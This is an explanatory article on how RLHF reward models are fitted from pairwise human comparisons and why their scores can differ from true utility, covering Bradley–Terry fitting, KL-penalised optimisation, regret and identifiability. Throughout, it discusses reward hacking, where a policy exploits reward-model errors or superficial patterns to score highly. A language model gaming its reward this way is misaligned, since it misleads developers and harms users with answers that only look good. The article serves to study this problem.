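# Why reward models trained on noisy human feedback differ from true human utility

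## How a reward model is learned from human comparisons

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how favourably people would judge the response. Developers fit it to human judgements and then use it in place of human judges, because training a language model requires scoring far more responses than a team of people could score by hand. This is part of a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, where it became well known in 2017, and then applied it to text. By 2022 OpenAI had used RLHF to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that followed instructions.

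A reward model learns from human judgements that are incomplete, partly wrong, and made by people who disagree. Its scores can therefore differ from true utility, which is how good a response really is by the designers' intended standard.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. That choice became a line of training data containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. GPT-4's answer was correct, longer and more cautious, but this record doesn't show which of these qualities led the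 rater to prefer it.

### Collecting the comparisons

Developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text, and they usually train it further on answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning terms, this model is a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. The reference policy is the policy before developers optimise it against a reward model.

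Next, people compare its responses. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, and gathered rankings on some 33,000 prompts. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking yields a comparison for every pair of responses, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them all together as independent examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so the team switched to processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

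Researchers ask people for comparisons mostly because they are easier to give. Liu and colleagues point out that people can often say which of two answers is better when they would struggle to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or tact rarely have a single correct answer to imitate.

The meaning of "better" still depends on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". So even a contractor who followed the training instructions perfectly judged responses by a somewhat different standard from the one used in the final evaluations.

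### Fitting the scores

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Write r(a) and r(b) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The model gives the chance that a person prefers a to b as

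P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 of 100 raters would choose the Ramaphosa answer. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference.

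Fitting means looking for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With n comparisons, in each of which a rater preferred response w to response l, developers maximise the average log-likelihood:

(1/n) × the sum over all comparisons of log σ(r(w) − r(l)).

A choice changes the scores only a little if the reward model already gave it a high probability. If the rater picks Ramaphosa, the term is log 0.82, or about −0.20, and the adjustment widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to 0.18, the probability the model gave to Zuma. If the rater picks Zuma, the term is about −1.70, and the adjustment goes the other way in proportion to 0.82. Over many raters, the adjustments balance when the predicted probability of each answer matches the share of raters who chose it. If 7 raters in 10 picked Ramaphosa, the best-fitting difference between the scores would be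 log(7/3), about 0.85. An accidental click affects that figure as much as a carefully considered choice.

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the weights of the whole network. Because the same weights produce every score, a comparison about South African politics also shifts the scores of answers that no rater has seen. The method needs this because the policy will write millions of new responses, but it also introduces errors. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues argue in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) that rewards are inaccurate on inputs outside the training data because the network spreads very limited feedback over a huge space of possible text. They also stress that the Bradley–Terry formula is only one possible assumption about how a person's inner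 standard produces a choice.

### Optimising the policy

Once developers have a reward model, they train the policy to generate responses that score well. Many use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An update then makes the responses that scored higher than expected more likely and the others less likely. The algorithm limits the size of each update, and the cycle repeats.

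Left to maximise the score alone, this process could carry the policy anywhere the reward model happens to give a high number. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and for each prompt they maximise

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the reference policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each response that π writes, we divide its probability under π by its probability under π_ref and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if the two policies are identical and large if π often writes responses that π_ref almost never writes.

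The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. (Ouyang and colleagues use β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse of the β in this formula.) *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

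The objective has an exact solution, which is worth having because it shows what optimisation does to each response y to a prompt x:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check the solution by rewriting the objective in terms of π*. For any policy π, the objective equals (1/β) × [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)]. Since Z(x) does not depend on π and the divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

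Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the reference policy answers "Ramaphosa" 20% of the time and "Zuma" 80% of the time, with the same scores as before. At β = 1, the odds of Ramaphosa rise by a factor of e^1.5, about 4.5, and its probability reaches 53%. At β = 4, the factor is e^6, about 403, and the probability reaches 99%. The divergence from the reference policy is 0.26 at β = 1 and 1.54 at β = 4.

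Real training only approximates this solution, and some developers drop the penalty. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the penalised objective but sets the penalty's weight to zero in its experiments. In theory, that corresponds to unlimited β, with all probability going to the top-scoring response. The limit on each update and a short training run kept the policies from reaching that extreme.

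Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model that requires no further training of the policy. A developer draws n responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If the reference policy says "Ramaphosa" one time in five, four draws contain that answer at least once with probability 59%, and sixteen draws with probability 97%. Like β, n controls how strongly the method selects for high scores, and a larger n means stronger selection. The method must generate n responses for every one it delivers, and it can only choose among responses the policy was already fairly likely to write. It is useful for experiments because the selection pressure is easy to vary. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure based on word overlap with a reference summary. They found that summary quality peaked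 at a smaller n and at a much lower level when they selected for ROUGE.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the exponential solution and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = (1/β) × log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + (1/β) × log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula expresses the probability of a rater's choice in terms of the policy, so developers can fit the policy to the comparisons in one step. Liu and colleagues describe the result as maximum likelihood estimation under the same preference model, with the reward implicit in the policy's probabilities. Faulty comparisons and a faulty preference model therefore affect direct preference optimisation too, and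 most of what holds for reward models also holds for it. However, the basic method learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while a separate reward model can score new responses from the policy during training.

### Where developers still use learned reward models

Developers can train models on some tasks without human judgement, because a program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. Much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from training on these "verifiable rewards". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked. Developers still use learned reward models for tasks of that kind.

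*Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), divides a language model's training between automatic checks and a learned reward model, as is usual. Its eight stages use automatically checked mathematics and code early on and the reward model only in the last. The team put the reward model last because they consider it the reward most open to exploitation and wanted to limit the language model's exposure to it. That stage raised the win rate on a set of hard open-ended prompts from 83% to 89%, and on creative writing from 39% to 53%. However, the team describe Bradley–Terry scores as "unbounded and noisy" and note that a higher score does not always mean a better response. They also left prompts with complicated instructions out of this stage, because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether a response had met all the constraints.

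Yin and colleagues tried to isolate what the reward model contributes. They trained copies of one small base model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the type of reward. One copy was trained on mathematics with an automatic checker, and another on chat prompts with a reward model. The first scored 79.8% on a standard mathematics test and the second 79.2%. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, the first won 30% of its comparisons and the second 61%. Part of that gap comes from the prompts. When the prompts were the same, using the reward model instead of the checker added 13 points on questions from many subjects but only 4 on competition mathematics.

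In both studies, another language model judged the open-ended responses, so these gains reflect an AI judge's opinion. They are decent evidence that reward models teach something checkers miss, but weaker evidence of how much people would value it.

Several recent systems use a generative reward model, a language model that evaluates a response in text before giving a verdict. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses automatic checkers where possible and, for other tasks, a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference. This model is trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses with the same logistic loss as an ordinary reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar stage, in which a generative reward model compares every pair of responses to a prompt. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, conventional reward models and generative ones. It reports that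 conventional reward models give steady signals but are easier to exploit through superficial patterns, while generative ones are harder to exploit but vary more between judgements.

### Where error can enter

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the method's problems into those with human feedback, the reward model and the policy. Its formal description of feedback also separates the person from the random noise in their reports, so there are four places to look for error.

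A comparison can be wrong because the rater is mistaken. Someone who believes that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa will choose the wrong answer in good faith, and so will anyone else with the same outdated belief. The recorded label can also differ from the rater's own view because of a slip or inattention.

The fitted model has to extend a limited set of labels to everything the policy might write. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the contractors whose labels had trained them, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the contractors agreed with each other. Some of the misses reflect differences between people, which no single score could predict.

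The last is optimisation, which uses the reward model's scores whether or not they are correct. If the reward model had swapped the two presidents' scores, the same formula at β = 4 would have cut the probability of the correct answer from 20% to less than 0.1%. Stiennon and colleagues saw a milder effect in their model's summaries, which improved under light optimisation but got worse under stronger optimisation, as judged by the people whose preferences the reward model was supposed to predict.

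## What true utility and the gap mean

Stiennon and colleagues used people's comparisons to show that heavily optimised summaries had got worse. People's choices are one standard for judging a response, but "true human utility" could refer to several others, and researchers often don't say which they mean. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, most of them highly cited. By their count, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The first figure is somewhat uncertain because two readers judging the same paper on this point agreed only about 75% of the time.

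### Four standards for one answer

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat. The model replies, warmly and confidently, that the rice is fine if the user reheats it until it steams. This is wrong because the spores of *Bacillus cereus*, a common bacterium, survive cooking. The bacteria can then grow at room temperature and leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy.

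One standard is the rater's immediate approval. A rater who knows little about food safety and has many more comparisons to get through will probably like this answer. Another standard is the rater's informed judgement, which is what the same person would say after reflection and with all the relevant facts. A rater who knew about the toxin would presumably reject the answer.

The user's actual benefit depends on whether the rice makes them ill. Most people who eat such rice don't fall ill, and a user who stays well has saved a meal. The answer did that user some good, though an informed judge would call it bad advice.

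The average benefit across a population can differ again. Suppose that of 100 people who follow the advice, 97 save a meal worth 1 unit each and 3 fall ill at a cost of 50 units each. The average is (97 − 150)/100, or about −0.5 units, although 97 of the 100 came out ahead. (These numbers are invented, and weighing one person's illness against another's lunch raises problems of its own.)

Reward models learn from what raters record, which is closest to approval at the moment. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged, in a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, that their method fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. A high score for the rice answer is therefore correct if the standard is approval at the moment, but seriously wrong if the standard is informed judgement.

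### Label error, proxy gap and regret

Let U be the true utility of a response, measured by whatever standard the designers have chosen. A reward model can differ from U in three ways that are easy to confuse.

Label error is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the lower score to the response the rater chose. Developers usually report the opposite figure, accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as agreement with the true reward on which of two responses is better. This is stricter than agreement with the labels, which can be wrong. The paper also warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead, because the reward model scores only the current policy's responses during training.

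The proxy gap of a policy π is the amount by which its average score overstates its average true utility:

G(π) = E_π[r − U], with r and U on the same scale.

Regret is the true utility that the policy misses out on:

Regret(π) = (highest E[U] of any attainable policy) − E_π[U].

The formula for regret does not contain r. A reward model affects regret only through the policy that it helps to produce.

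Of three answers to the rice question, a clear, correct one has a true utility of 9, a vague one has 5, and the pleasant wrong one has 1. The table shows the results for four reward models when the policy always gives the top-scoring answer.

| Error in the reward model | Scores (correct, vague, wrong) | Pairs in the wrong order | r − U for the chosen answer | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 to everything | 12, 8, 4 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
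| Swaps vague and wrong | 9, 1, 5 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps correct and vague | 5, 9, 1 | 1 of 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Scores correct too low | 4, 5, 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 4 |

Adding 3 to every score gives a non-zero difference but no regret. Swapping the vague and wrong answers also causes no regret, because the correct answer still comes top. Swapping the correct and vague answers puts just one pair in the wrong order too, but it causes a regret of 4 points. When the correct answer's score is too low, the policy loses 4 points even though the score of the answer it gives is exactly right.

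A short calculation shows why constant errors drop out. Let π be a policy with the highest attainable expected score, and π_best one with the highest attainable true utility. Then

Regret(π) ≤ E_π[r − U] − E_π_best[r − U],

because π's expected score is at least as high as π_best's. Regret is therefore limited by how much more the scores overstate the policy obtained than the best one. An error that is the same for both cancels.

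Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts regret in practice. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each model in turn as the true utility for the other nine. Their formal regret compares only policies within the same KL divergence of the reference policy, and runs from 0 for the best of these to 1 for the worst. Because the best such policy is hard to compute, they instead measured how much of the improvement from training on the "true" reward a policy achieved when it trained on the proxy.

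Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with that fraction under best-of-n and 0.61 under proximal policy optimisation. Reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different results. All ten reward models started from the same language model and differed mainly in how many labels the team had flipped, so the correlation might well be weaker among reward models that differ in more ways.

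"Reward hacking" often appears alongside these terms, but it can involve a different threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term when a policy optimised for the proxy has lower true reward than the base policy it is compared with. If a base policy gave the three rice answers equally often, its average utility would be 5. A policy that always gives the vague answer also has an average utility of 5, so it isn't reward hacking by this definition, even though its regret is 4.

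### Putting r and U on one scale

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) defines the "Alignment Gap" as the expected value of r − U. But comparisons identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues point out, so they do not provide an r from which U can be meaningfully subtracted.

The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the KL penalty. In the exponential solution, adding f(x) multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(β f(x)), so this factor cancels. A developer could add 100 to every score on cooking questions without changing the policy, but the "gap" on those questions would grow by 100 points.

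Gaikwad deals with this by assuming that r and U both lie between 0 and 1. Bradley–Terry scores have no such limits, and there is more than one way to squeeze them into that range. Suppose the correct rice answer has a true utility of 0.9 and the three raw scores are 2, 1 and 0. If we stretch the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, the correct answer gets 1.0 and r − U is 0.1. If we use the logistic function instead, it gets 0.88 and r − U is −0.02. Even the sign depends on the choice. The limits also rule out one of Gaikwad's conclusions, that the gap can grow without bound as optimisation pressure rises, since two numbers between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1. (In a theorem about how many comparisons it takes to resolve a shared error, Gaikwad uses "gap" for regret instead.)

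Matching the scales means fixing both a zero point and a unit. To fix the zero point, we can shift the scores on each prompt so that r and U have the same average over the reference policy's responses. The gap then starts at zero, and any later gap is the amount by which the scores have improved more than true utility. The reward model that adds 3 to everything then has no gap. The one that scores the correct answer too low has a gap of about 1.7 if the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, because optimisation raises its average score from 3.3 to 5 while true utility stays at 5.

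Comparisons alone can't convert Bradley–Terry scores into units such as meals saved or days of illness, because a one-unit difference in score is only one unit of log-odds that a rater will choose one response over another. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) offers a partial solution. It models the utility of a response as a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. Comparisons leave the zero point and unit of this utility open, so the method adds two "anchors", the probabilities that the utility exceeds each of two set marks. Suppose 84% of ratings put a response above 4, for "acceptable", and 50% put it above 7, for "good". Then r is 7, because half of a normal distribution lies above its mean, and s is about 3, because about 84% lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean. This gives the scores a definite scale, but it is the raters'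 own, so if U is the user's health, somebody still has to find out how users' health turned out.

### When an imperfect reward model costs nothing

In a paper subtitled "Why the Gap Always Wins", Gaikwad argues that no training method can stop the gap from growing with optimisation unless r − U is zero everywhere. This is too strong as a claim about regret, because a constant nonzero error causes no regret. Gaikwad's proof also assumes that the error tends to be larger where the score is higher, which need not be true.

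Regret is zero exactly when no attainable policy has higher expected true utility than the trained policy. The conditions the reward model must meet for this depend on how strongly training optimizes the policy against it.

With unlimited optimisation over all possible responses, the policy gives only top-scoring ones. This guarantees zero regret if and only if every response with the top score also has the highest true utility, so mistakes further down the ranking don't matter. The condition must hold for every prompt that users actually send, and a single bad response with the top score breaks it, even an odd one that no rater has ever seen.

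If training instead has a limit on KL divergence, and the limit binds, the requirement is much tighter. The best policy within the limit has the exponential form from the previous section, with U in place of r. A policy trained on r matches it only if r equals a fixed positive multiple of U, plus a constant for each prompt, across everything the reference policy might write. Getting the order right is not enough. (A perfect reward model would also leave some regret if we compared its policy with the best one free of any limit, because the limit keeps some probability on worse responses.)

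*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally.

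A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still misrank policies, because expected reward is an average. Suppose the correct, vague and wrong rice answers have scores of 9, 6 and 1 and utilities of 9, 5 and 1. A policy that gives the correct answer 55% of the time and the wrong one 45% of the time averages 5.4 on both measures. Compared with always giving the vague answer, that is better in true utility (5.4 against 5) but worse in score (5.4 against 6). However, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, some imperfect but informative proxy is unhackable.

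Hackability is not the same as regret. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is worth 1 and the proxy leaves out the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable, yet a robot could earn the maximum proxy reward and skip the kitchen, with a regret of 1. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each, the proxy is hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom more than cleaning only the kitchen, which is worth more. But a robot that maximises this proxy cleans all three rooms and has no regret. Regret also depends on which policies are attainable. If the robot's battery lasted for only two rooms, it might clean the attic and bedroom and lose 2 points.

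Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. Their theorem is good evidence that nearly any learned reward model could misdirect training in some cases, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Whether there is a true utility to measure against

All these definitions assume that U exists. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan, Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single utility function captures what a person values.

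People often form their preferences when asked, rather than consulting a settled ranking. They draw on values and reasons, and the result can change with how the question is framed, when it is asked and which options they are used to. A record that someone preferred one response to another doesn't include those reasons, so it is hard to know what that person would say about a new case.

Some values may also be incomparable. Tan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. If they were equally good, adding a small bonus to one would decide the choice, but often it wouldn't. Assigning each option a single number can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.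 Tan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

Finally, satisfying a preference may not make the person better off. People adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings and come to want what is available there. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that separating distorted preferences from sound ones requires judgements about human flourishing that cannot be derived from the preferences themselves. Someone who takes up a new way of life may also come to value different things without being better informed than before, so "judgement after reflection" may not give a single answer.

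These are serious objections to the idea of one true human utility, but researchers can still measure a gap against a stated standard. A food-safety specialist with the relevant research to hand could judge whether the rice answer is accurate, whatever the user's preferences. Tan and colleagues provide much of this reply. They observe that raters usually judge responses against criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness rather than reporting what they want for themselves. They also accept a single reward for narrow tasks such as maths homework or travel planning, where people readily trade one value off against another. They mainly object to using such rewards for a general assistant that serves someone across many parts of life.

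Incomparable values need not rule out measurement either, if we report regret as a range. Suppose the correct rice answer scores 9 for safety and 5 for warmth, and the wrong one scores 1 and 8. If reasonable people would give safety anywhere from 50% to 90% of the weight, the regret from giving the wrong answer lies between 2.5 and 6.9, so the wrong answer is worse under all of those weightings. In the emigration case, the range for either choice would probably include zero, in which case we could not say that the person had chosen badly.

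The drawback of this reply is that a gap then means little unless we know what standard it is measured against. In Smart and colleagues' sample, 91% of papers did not specify which group's values were meant. A developer can also make a gap disappear by picking an easier standard. For example, the rice answer deserves its high score if the standard is immediate approval.

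## What pairwise comparisons fail to record

Even if a rater applied the developers' chosen standard without mistakes, the rater's comparisons would leave out much of what the rater knows about the responses, no matter how many comparisons the developers collected.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) makes this idea exact by treating a source of feedback as a function f that takes a utility function and returns the resulting data. If f(U₁) = f(U₂), nobody can tell from the data which of the two is the rater's utility function. Feedback is lossy if this happens for at least one pair of different utility functions. The true one is then only "partially identifiable", which means that even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a set of candidates.

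The missing information is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use, but it can become harmful when the use changes. For example, Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations in a simulator can be enough to find the best behaviour there, yet leave the reward completely undetermined wherever a real robot's actions have different effects.

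### Level, reasons and unseen responses

Pairwise comparisons don't record how good the responses to a prompt are overall. Picking the less dangerous of two dangerous answers can leave the same record as picking the better of two excellent ones. Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change which policy is best. But overall quality does matter when deciding whether the best available answer is good enough to send. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

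Comparisons on a single prompt can leave more than one constant unknown. If raters compare answer a with b and answer c with d, but never compare across the two pairs, their choices don't show whether a is better than c. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), fixing one constant determines all the scores only if a chain of comparisons connects every item.

Comparisons also omit the rater's reasons. Suppose an answer's utility to a rater is a if it is correct, plus b if it is long, and every correct answer in the data happens to be long and every wrong one short. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who cares only about correctness (a = 2, b = 0) and one who cares only about length (a = 0, b = 2) will both choose the correct answer 88% of the time, so their data look the same. If they instead compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one, the first rater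 will choose the correct answer 88% of the time and the second only 12%. More data of the original kind would not distinguish the two raters.

Comparisons carry no direct information about responses that nobody has compared. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that fitting a Bradley–Terry model minimises the average divergence between the real choice rates and the predicted ones. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so pairs that never appear have no effect on the fit. The reward model's scores for uncompared responses therefore depend on how the network generalises, which becomes important once optimisation leads the policy to write unfamiliar responses.

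*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that developers typically compare each response only once, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes, had over 26,000 comparisons per model on average.

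### Why strength of preference depends on mistakes

A pairwise comparison records which answer the rater preferred, but not by how much. In one pair, the better answer might be ahead by 0.1 units of utility because one sentence reads more smoothly. In another, it might be ahead by 5 because the worse answer would make the user ill. A rater who never makes mistakes picks the better answer every time in both pairs, so the labels don't show that the second choice matters fifty times as much as the first.

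Now suppose the rater sometimes errs, exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula describes. The rater picks the better answer 52.5% of the time in the first pair, since σ(0.1) ≈ 0.525, and 99.3% of the time in the second, since σ(5) ≈ 0.993. Taking the log-odds of these rates gives back 0.1 and 5. So developers can recover the strength of a preference only because the rater makes mistakes, and makes fewer of them when the difference in utility is larger.

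Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with noise of this form narrow down the reward further than noiseless ones, which generally reveal only how the options rank. They stress that the result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on unlimited data, in which raters judge each pair many times.

Pairwise comparisons measure strong preferences especially poorly. If 100 raters judged the second pair, there would be a 51% chance that none of them picked the worse answer, and the best-fitting difference would then be infinite. Raters would pick the worse answer about 7 times in 1,000 if the difference were 5 and about once if it were 7, which makes the two hard to distinguish. With one label per pair, a reward model can estimate such rates only by pooling pairs that the network treats as similar.

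Sun and colleagues argue that this loss need not matter, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. That is true for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, but training with a KL penalty also uses the size of the differences. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer in our two pairs half the time, and β = 1. With the correct differences of 0.1 and 5, training gains 2.47 units of utility across the two prompts at a total divergence of 0.65. If the reward model instead gives both pairs a difference of 2.5, training gains only 2.16 units, and the divergence rises to 0.85 because the policy moves a long way on the prompt where there is little to gain.

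*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm can always find the preferred policy from pairwise comparisons, even when the comparisons contain no errors. For example, suppose one policy is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a request for a poem. Two developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would provide identical comparisons, so any algorithm would give them both the same policy, and one developer would have preferred the other policy.

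The proof works only if no available policy is best on both prompts. Whitfill and Slocum found signs of such trade-offs in a run of direct preference optimisation, where 27% of the prompts they tracked ended with a higher loss than at the start. The theorem would not apply to a rater whose mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, because the choice rates would then show how much each prompt mattered.

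### Testing the Bradley–Terry assumptions

The inferred strength of a preference is therefore only as accurate as the assumed link between utility and choice. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each response has a fixed utility, that the rater adds a personal error to each, and that the rater chooses the response with the higher total. They also assume that the difference between the two errors follows the same logistic distribution for all prompts and responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar assumptions and adds that they often fail in practice.

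Giving each response a single score can lead to wrong predictions when raters weigh unlike qualities. Suppose a rater is torn between a safe answer and a warm one and picks each half the time, so the two have equal scores. We then correct a spelling mistake in the safe answer. The rater picks the corrected version over the original 99.3% of the time, which implies a score difference of 5. The formula therefore predicts that the corrected version will also beat the warm answer 99.3% of the time. But the rater will probably still be torn, as in the hard choices that Tan and colleagues describe.

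A single number per response also rules out cycles. But suppose a rater picks whichever answer is better on two out of three qualities:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | a | b | c |
| Clarity | b | c | a |
| Tone | c | a | b |

A rater may prefer answer a to b, b to c, and c to a. If the rater chooses the preferred answer 70% of the time and all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the answers equal scores and predicts a 50% chance for each answer in every pair. If the data contain ten times as many comparisons of a with b as of each other pair, the best fit ranks a first, c second and b last. The rater's preferences are the same in both cases, so the change in ranking comes entirely from how often each pair is compared.

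The logistic curve is a further assumption. Sun and colleagues also describe an older model with Gaussian errors. Under that model, choice rates of 52.5% and 99.3% would mean that the strong preference is about 39 times as large as the weak one, rather than 50 times.

Whitfill and Slocum tested the Bradley–Terry formula by asking five people how much they would pay to improve a response, across more than 25,000 pairs. The amounts had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. They take this as evidence against Bradley–Terry, but it is weak because the formula describes a rater's errors on a given pair and doesn't restrict how the true differences vary between pairs. They also found that a model trained on the payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This is stronger evidence, although squared error also penalises scores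 that are proportional to the payments but in different units.

Correlations can compare rewards and scores measured in different units. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on binary choices with direct preference optimisation. It ranked 71% of new pairs correctly, but the differences between its implied rewards had a correlation of only 0.29 with the differences between the scores in the dataset. Language models produced those scores, so the correlation measures agreement with AI judges, not people, about how strongly one response is preferred to another.

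The most damaging assumption may be that raters are equally consistent on all prompts. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the formula makes the two improvements equally large. We can model consistency as a factor c that varies by prompt, so that the choice rate is σ(c × utility difference). The fitted difference is then c times the true one.

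| What separates the two answers | True difference | Consistency c | Choice rate | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious spelling mistake | 0.1 | 50 | 99.3% | 5 |
| Obviously dangerous advice | 5 | 1 | 99.3% | 5 |
| Dangerous advice that is hard to spot | 5 | 0.02 | 52.5% | 0.1 |

In this example, the reward model would assign fifty times as much reward to fixing the spelling mistake as to removing the hidden danger. These numbers are invented, and Whitfill and Slocum's case is also a thought experiment, but faults do differ in how easy they are to see. A reward model can rank every pair here correctly and still get the priorities between prompts badly wrong.

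### When the model of the rater is slightly wrong

No model of a rater will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this question for demonstrations, where a learner watches a person act and infers what the person wants.

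They show that a model can be arbitrarily close to a person's real behaviour and still lead to a very wrong reward. For any dataset of continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is within any chosen KL divergence of the assumed model, in every situation and for every possible reward. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate parameters. If the candidate parameters are unbounded, the error can be arbitrarily large.

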